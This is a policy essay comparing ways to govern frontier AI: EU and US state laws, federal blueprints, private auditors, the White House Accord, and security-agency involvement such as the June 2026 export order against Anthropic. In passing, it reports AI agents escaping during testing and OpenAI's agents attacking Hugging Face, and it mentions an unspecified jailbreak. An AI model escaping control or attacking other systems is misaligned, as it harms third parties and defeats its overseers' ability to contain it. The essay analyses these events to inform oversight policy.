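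Any case against the two companies will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market, because the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 55, however, requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a court ruled that the exemption applied, the EU's powers would be weakest in the months before release, when voluntary testers do much of their work.

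The AI Office has also opened reporting channels for people outside government. Employees and contractors can report a provider anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think its provider has broken the rules. The public has a complaints tool too, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models.

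### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires companies to follow safety rules that they write themselves. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties cover those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns.

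The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just reaches the revenue threshold, this is 0.2% of a year's sales, compared with 3% under the EU Act. A developer can now be penalized for breaking its own framework, but it can still write a weak one, or weaken a strong one as long as it publishes its reasons. ARI criticizes all such state laws for not guaranteeing that a framework is adequate. The criticism is serious because even the best framework in SaferAI's assessment earned only about a third of the possible marks.

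New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated when she signed it in December 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and publish annual reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record of how it works in practice.

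### Chinese filing and American consumer law

China already requires a check before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The authorities can delay a launch by withholding registration.

A technical document from 2024 requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for such an assessment. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

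Chinese companies have continued to release competitive models under these rules, which suggests that compulsory filing need not stop an industry from developing. But the system provides little evidence about whether a state can test for the dangers that concern CAISI and UK AISI, because the 2024 tests focus on political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy. The 2023 rules also exclude models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they might not have covered an agent that escaped during an internal test.

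The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, but under consumer law the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by nearly any company. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, which CAISI cannot do.

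Under the FTC's law, the agency can treat a company's claim as deceptive if the company advertises safeguards it does not use. Acting against a company that honestly describes its weak safeguards is harder, because the FTC would have to show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under this law, so it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company later breaks it. The law also does not let the agency routinely examine models before release.

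### Two blueprints for a federal law

OpenAI and ARI both want Congress to fill the gap, and both want government testing to become compulsory.

| | ARI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year | Developers of the most capable models, with thresholds still to be set |
| Safety standards | A regulator sets binding minimum standards and updates them on a fixed cycle | Companies publish their own frameworks and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable |
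| Government testing | Starts at once and covers models in internal use | Before public release, once CAISSI has the staff and equipment |
| Stopping a release | Emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it | CAISSI recommends changes, but the developer decides |
| State laws | States may set stricter rules | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks |

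The main disagreement is about who decides what to do when the government and the company interpret a test result differently. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, which would have to publish the findings and its response. A bad result would then bring the company bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if harm followed. ARI argues that further development or release should stop until the two sides settle any dispute over whether a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI has an obvious interest in its own position, since such a stop would delay its products.

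ARI's plan also suggests that a legal duty can involve as much contact between officials and developers as a testing agreement. Under a system modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, a standing team would examine each developer's safety practices. Developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of any major change, on how far AI systems were automating their research.

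### Slow rules, thin expertise and defensive answers

Critics say that legislation cannot keep up with AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years after the proposal. Lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement is also slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and five months later the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. By contrast, OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day after CAISI's tests, though repairing software is much simpler than proving that someone broke the law.

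Supporters reply that the statute itself need not change often. It can set the duties and powers and leave the technical detail to something easier to revise, as the EU did with its Code. ARI would have the regulator update its standards regularly, without ever lowering the level of safety they provide, and use emergency orders for unforeseen dangers. This seems a good answer for standards but a weaker one for investigations, because the rights to see the evidence and to reply take time, even as they protect companies from arbitrary penalties.

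Expertise is harder to secure by law, because a government can give itself the right to inspect a model's weights without employing anyone who knows what to look for. The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of 60 experts. But in an open letter to EU leaders in the autumn of 2026, The Future Society and other civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, according to a summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

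Both American blueprints recognise the problem and call for special powers to hire technical staff. They differ over what should happen if the government still has too few. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISSI missed the deadline for testing it. This protects companies from an incompetent or overloaded agency, but it would also let Congress make the duty meaningless by underfunding the tests. ARI expects the government to run short of capacity as the number of examinations grows, and would then let accredited private firms do part of the work under government supervision.

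The objection about candour is the hardest to test. A company that faces a fine for an incomplete answer will ask its lawyers to write it, and Article 91 allows lawyers to supply the information. Lawyers are unlikely to volunteer an engineer's half-formed worry about a model. An engineer talking to UK AISI might mention it, because neither side expects the conversation to lead to a penalty.

ARI tries to reduce this caution by promising that no developer would face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone", and by protecting companies that correct their own errors in good faith. This should make honesty less risky, but some caution would remain because a truthful report could still lead examiners to a separate violation, and ARI offers no immunity from lawsuits. Defenders of legal duties can answer that guarded replies from every company may be more useful than frank ones from the few that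 volunteer. That depends on which companies pose the greatest risk, and nobody has measured how much either kind of regime leaves out.

American critics also fear that companies will face different rules in each state. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on frontier safety for this reason. But it also describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as sharing common requirements, which suggests that the conflict is still fairly small. ARI would let compliance with federal law satisfy a state rule only where the federal rule is at least as protective. This would keep states free to act first, but would cause some duplication. If Congress overrode the state laws before passing duties of its own, only the FTC and developers' own promises would constrain them.

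Politics affects legal duties too. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to add to the tension. The Commission could come under pressure to treat the two companies leniently, much as White House objections reportedly threatened UK AISI's access to new models. If it gave way, it would still have its legal powers and could use them later. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times. A federal statute would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

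## The case for private auditors

Under ARI's plan for a federal law, accredited private firms would help if government examiners had too much to do. Supporters of private auditing would give these firms most of the work from the start. The government would set the goals, license the auditors, or do both, and developers would deal mainly with the auditors. In the autumn of 2026, the White House and the largest American developers moved some way towards this arrangement, but without having the government set the goals or license the auditors.

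### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first set out the theory in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, a government sets the required result but not the methods. In banking, for example, it could set a minimum level for consumers' access to credit. It then licenses several private regulators, and each company buys services from one of them. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors its client and penalises violations. To keep its licence, it must show that its approach achieves the government's result. This should stop regulators from winning clients by being lenient, so that they compete on price and better methods instead.

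*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark, applies the idea to the most capable models. Private bodies would develop technical standards and tests, and monitor companies. The paper argues, in part, that AI agents will soon let small teams do far more of this work, and that competition is the quickest way to find out how to use the agents.

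The scheme depends on the government being able to measure the result. It can't count the catastrophes an AI auditor prevented the way it can count loans, and a year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the auditor was any good. So officials would have to judge the auditor's methods, which takes much of the expertise they had hoped to hire. They also have no agreed test to rely on. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI chiefs from the NSA and NIST, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment".

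### Why not leave it to officials?

AI developers can pay skilled testers far more than a civil service can. A private auditor can charge enough to compete for those testers, and it can expand with demand without asking a legislature for money. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

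An auditor can also change its tests when a new kind of model appears, whereas a detailed regulation could soon be obsolete, as The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out.

Events in 2026 strengthened the political argument for private auditors. The administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model, and it reportedly kept British officials away from others. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the industry's support for a new testing body as partly a reaction to that suspension. A private auditor does not take orders from a minister, but a government determined to keep outsiders away from a model could presumably stop a private auditor too.

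The claim about skill was still largely a forecast at the start of 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Among the nonprofits, METR had roughly 21–50 employees and Apollo Research roughly 15–20. UK AISI, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, so its team was larger than either nonprofit's.

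Brundage and colleagues think specialists could team up with large accounting, law and security firms, which seems the most likely way for the field to grow quickly. But many of the experts auditors would need hold shares in AI developers. The paper recommends that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they examine and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs.

### The White House Accord

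The Accord describes four layers of checks, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Mascellino set out:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team: its members check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
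- An outside auditor or evaluator: it independently assesses whether the controls are working.
- A board committee: independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and see that the company acts on them.

On 3 December 2026, about two months after the signing, administration officials met the six companies and agreed dates. In the White House statement, as the Singaporean broadcaster CNA quoted it, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of the statement, including a promise to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the same day. The companies also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committees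 is weaker, as the companies only "will aim" to have them meet by that date to review compliance.

Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will check. The auditor could help write them, but it would then be judging its own work, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assessment strictly separate from consulting.

The Accord also doesn't settle what an auditor must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. No federal agency supervises compliance. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets the required result and can take away a licence. The Accord borrows their private regulators but omits the government oversight meant to keep them accountable. The signatories do say it may eventually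 make sense to turn the measures into law.

### What an auditor can see and conclude

An "audit" of an AI company can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence readers can place in a finding. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but they are frank about what cheaper audits miss. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

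| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | A conclusion it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | One system from the outside, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | "In three weeks we found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
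| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, records of safety decisions, and staff in several departments | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
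| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could carry out only limited audits immediately. They expected moderate audits to be possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend limited audits as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate audits as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the government would probably have to take part in audits that provide very high assurance, because auditors would need national-security information.

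A favourable finding from a low-level audit can be correct but misleading. An auditor might find a company's public chatbot well controlled while a more capable internal model, with wider permissions, runs under weaker safeguards. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A limited audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered that test, and a moderate audit would have covered it only if the auditor had chosen to examine it.

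Findings also go out of date, for example when a developer relaxes a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to make a certificate lapse.

The Accord's auditor has to say whether a company's controls work as intended. A limited audit is a poor basis for that judgment because the auditor takes much of what the company says about itself on trust. A moderate audit would be better, but it takes months, so an auditor hired at the end of December couldn't finish one before the board committees are due to meet in January. The directors would probably have to rely on what the company's own staff told them.

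### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has promised closer access than the Accord requires. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a post on 12 September 2026 that the company would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" (reproduced in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA*). The Indian news agency ANI reported the same month that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

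An evaluator who works inside the company might notice a risky experiment while it is under way, whereas a visiting auditor would have to know to ask about it. Permanent access also helps keep findings current. In these respects the promise resembles a high-assurance audit, but it may still fall short of one because an ordinary employee can't usually see everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues would also require that the funding come from outside the company and that an oversight body receive the full reports. Both promises are voluntary, so the companies can decide how far the access goes.

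### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would fund the new body, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their models, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and publicly downloadable ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers comply.

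The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency, similar to the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration, too, was considering an independent regulator that would work with the industry.

The partnership with the government then stalled. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. According to reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic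 Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would issue guidelines on reporting incidents and decide what qualifications auditors need. Its planners disagreed about whether it should also test models. Some favoured testing because they thought the government's own centre lacked the resources.

Without government backing, the body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. A federal law authorised FINRA, and the SEC must approve its rules, as the law professor Andrew Tuch told Le360. Competitors who agree on when to release products may be accused of running a cartel unless a law protects them. A voluntary body also couldn't make a developer outside the group submit its models. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not define the rules for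 everyone.

Congress could solve these problems with a statute, but that would raise the constitutional question in Frazier's title of how much public power a legislature can give a private organisation. FINRA's defenders justify its powers partly by pointing to the SEC's control over it. A private regulator would gain authority by giving up some political independence. The planners may not expect much independence anyway, since their candidates for senior posts reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and technology advisers from the Biden and Trump administrations.

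The government could still become involved. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the Super Intelligence Force may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation.

### Bills in California and Illinois

Some state legislators have tried to give private auditing a basis in law. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. As introduced, it would let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and it would help developers defend themselves in some lawsuits over harm. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public complain about them.

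Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The fixed date gives firms a more reliable reason to train auditors now than a voluntary scheme would. But if demand for audits grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, the deadline may reward firms that churn out cheap reports, a danger that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must obtain independent outside evaluations, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. This condition avoids worthless certificates, but a company that doesn't look very hard for assessors could use it as an excuse.

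### Who pays the auditor

Finance provides the main evidence against letting a company pay for its own examination. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid credit-rating agencies to grade their bonds, and an agency that graded harshly could lose the next contract. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in financial auditing, which they say turned into "rubber stamping" before 2008.

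In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argues that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. American history supports this view. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress kept private auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that would have government-approved standards and could revoke accreditation. The financial record therefore gives some support to private auditing under a public supervisor, but much less to the Accord, which has no such supervisor.

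An AI auditor would find it harder than an accounting firm does to stay independent of any one client. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that earned all its income in equal shares from the Accord's six signatories would get almost 17% from each. It could take on other kinds of work or audit smaller AI companies, or regulators could accept a higher limit.

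Supporters of private auditing have suggested several other ways to pay auditors. A regulator could collect the money and distribute it, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Insurers could hire the auditors, and they would want accurate audits because they lose money if an auditor misses a risk. Insurance seems promising for ordinary harms, but less so for a catastrophe that would cost more than any policy covers. Brundage and colleagues admit there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, and they recommend research into them rather than any particular option.

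Auditors would still depend on developers for access even if someone else paid them. An auditor needs the company's permission to see its next model, so even a nonprofit that takes no fees may soften a criticism to avoid losing access. A law that guaranteed access would remove much of this pressure, but the auditor would then depend on the state for access.

### Who reads the report

Investors can read an accountant's opinion on a listed company, but under the Accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the signatory's own board, and the signatory does not have to publish the findings.

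Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, and a developer could train its next model on published test questions until it passed. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the auditor's full report to the company's executives and board and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else would get a shorter version that still stated what the auditor examined, the level of assurance and any reservations. METR has tried something similar, reading an unredacted safety document from a developer and then saying publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

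Private auditing works only if the auditor is free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. No framework in SaferAI's comparison included a promise of that freedom, and most contracts with evaluators remain confidential. Standard contract terms could fix this, particularly if a supervisor enforced them.

Giving the full report to a government body also creates difficulties. It might contain findings that officials would want to classify, and an organisation that held such reports on every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. But if only the company's board reads the report, a safety body hears about a dangerous model only when the company decides to tell it. The government would then depend on the developer's goodwill, as it does under a voluntary testing agreement, but its own scientists would not have tested the model.

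## The case for national-security partnership

A private auditor can tell an AI developer that its computers are poorly protected, but probably won't know if a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the developer's engineers, whereas an intelligence agency might. Supporters of a national-security partnership therefore want defence and intelligence agencies to lead the government's work with developers on the gravest risks. The agencies would share what they know, help protect the models and intervene in an emergency. The United States moved in this direction in 2026, with an export order against Anthropic in June and a task force under the director of national intelligence in October.

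### Theft, secret warnings and emergencies

A model's weights are computer files. A spy who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the developer can't take the copy back. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that developers face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. Their agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society, whose top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Only a government can carry out such a strategy, since a company can't impose sanctions or expel diplomats.

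Secret information could also help a company defend itself. If an agency warns a company that hackers plan to break in through a particular supplier, the company can guard against that attack instead of spreading its efforts over every possible one. Participants ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second.

National-security law also lets officials act before they have resolved their disagreements with a company. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was withdrawing two models from all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The European Commission has been far slower to respond to the attack on Hugging Face. The June order is good evidence that national-security powers are fast, but weaker evidence that security agencies need to hold them, because it came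 from the Commerce Department, the civilian department that houses NIST and its testing centre.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, the week after he met the heads of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He assigned it to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, according to the announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. It will also handle the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

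The table lists the people named as participants in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

| Role | Who |
|---|---|
| Chair | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence |
| Vice chairs | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, undersecretary of defense for research and engineering; Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management |
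| Members include | JD Vance, vice president; Scott Bessent, treasury secretary; Pete Hegseth, defense secretary |
| Outside participants | David Sacks, former White House AI adviser; Condoleezza Rice, former secretary of state |

Only two of the four leaders have security jobs. Kupor helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Clayton himself chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He expects AI governance to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. So far the Force looks more like a coordinating committee than an intelligence operation.

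The White House has released little about the Force, and most of what is known about its charter comes from press reports. The charter gives the Force 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The Force will also examine dangers to sectors including finance, energy, agriculture and the water supply.

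According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started the 120 days, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the Force agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the White House Accord, while Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government of incidents. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

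The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but its leaders have powers through their other posts. Ferguson's agency was already investigating AI laboratories, and Michael's department can buy a developer's product or refuse it. A company that turned down a request from the Force would be refusing officials who hold these powers.

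Democrats have criticised the arrangement for having no law behind it. Representative Lori Trahan said it was not a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

The Justice Department set up a separate task force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters, and will work with Clayton. This mission is closer to the protection from foreign theft that supporters of a partnership want.

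### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The administration's most direct intervention began after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a "frenzied process" that followed inside the administration.

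On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, even though the letter did not restrict use by Americans. The company said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

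Lawyers at Mayer Brown examined the legal basis in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce relied on two powers:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets officials require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

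Both uses were new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export so long as no technology or source code was transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. The lawyers accept that the reported danger gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but they say a worldwide requirement on those grounds had no precedent.

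Accounts differ on how serious the danger was. According to press reports that the lawyers cite, the jailbreak gave access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It added that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders have little other information.

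The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and said it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*). The company also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

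Supporters of the order can argue that it worked, since Anthropic fixed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards within weeks under government pressure. They can add that voluntary testing had missed the weakness, even though Anthropic had worked with the American government and UK AISI before launch to try to break those safeguards. But OpenAI had fixed ChatGPT Agent in a day without an order. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, an informal request might have achieved as much as the shutdown.

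No court decided whether Commerce had acted lawfully, so the department could use the same legal theory again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It dropped the case in early July, just after, and perhaps because, the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

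### Criteria that nobody has published

ARI's charge that the administration regularly holds back models on "unspecified criteria" applies to more companies than Anthropic. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

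These two cases support the word "unspecified" better than "regularly". OpenAI also received a request rather than an order. ARI's blueprint lists no other cases, but there may be more, because developers and officials have little reason to announce that a launch is late for security reasons.

The closest thing to an official answer is Lutnick's statement of 30 June, in which he said his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", so that the whole government agreed and America's lead in AI grew stronger. He did not say what the model had to pass. The word "approve" is awkward for the administration because its executive order had expressly ruled out a licence requirement ten days before the letter to Anthropic.

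A security official could object that a published threshold would show a hostile state which abilities worry Washington and let a developer train a model to score just below the line. This is a fair reason to keep test questions secret, but it doesn't explain why developers can't know roughly which abilities matter. Lawyers at Mayer Brown suggest that Commerce could publish technical parameters in a category of its control list for items it has not yet classified, which would apply the same rule to every developer.

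ARI's proposal would keep the speed but add a deadline. If its 72-hour emergency power had applied on 12 June, the order would have expired on 15 June. To extend it, the government would have had to go to court with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in statute. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but said they showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

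### Shared facilities, intelligence and costs

Most proposals for deeper partnership involve helping developers rather than stopping them. Gekker and colleagues recommend that the government share classified threat intelligence with laboratories, adapt its personnel vetting to jobs with access to sensitive AI, and invest in security jointly with companies.

A company can't act on a secret warning unless someone there is cleared to read it, so intelligence sharing depends on vetting. AI laboratories employ foreign citizens in important jobs, and foreign citizens have difficulty getting security clearances. A laboratory's uncleared security staff might therefore have to build defences for reasons that only their cleared colleagues know.

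The argument for sharing costs is that a theft of model weights would hurt others as well as the developer. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent expected losses of $60 million to the company and $200 million to everyone else. The company would lose money by buying it, though the country would gain. Public money could cover the company's shortfall for measures such as tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights, another of the priorities. It would also subsidise some very rich companies, so taxpayers might reasonably ask for something in return.

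In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry about models that developers use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. They suggest a bargain in which a company would tell the government about these models and receive access to energy and better security in return. The two sides would also prepare joint emergency plans. This could cover models that a scheme built around public release would miss, and it would give the company a reason to cooperate other than fear.

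Joint investment could include a shared secure facility, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories are the obvious hosts. Some of them design nuclear weapons, so they already have guarded sites, classified networks and scientists with clearances. A developer could bring a model there for tests that involve nuclear secrets, and the secrets would never have to leave. ARI also sees an advantage for government examiners in the national laboratories' special powers over hiring and pay. Such a facility would be poorly suited to everyday product development, because engineers without clearance would be shut out and the company would need the government's permission to access its own model. Using it for occasional tests, or to store especially sensitive weights, seems more practical.

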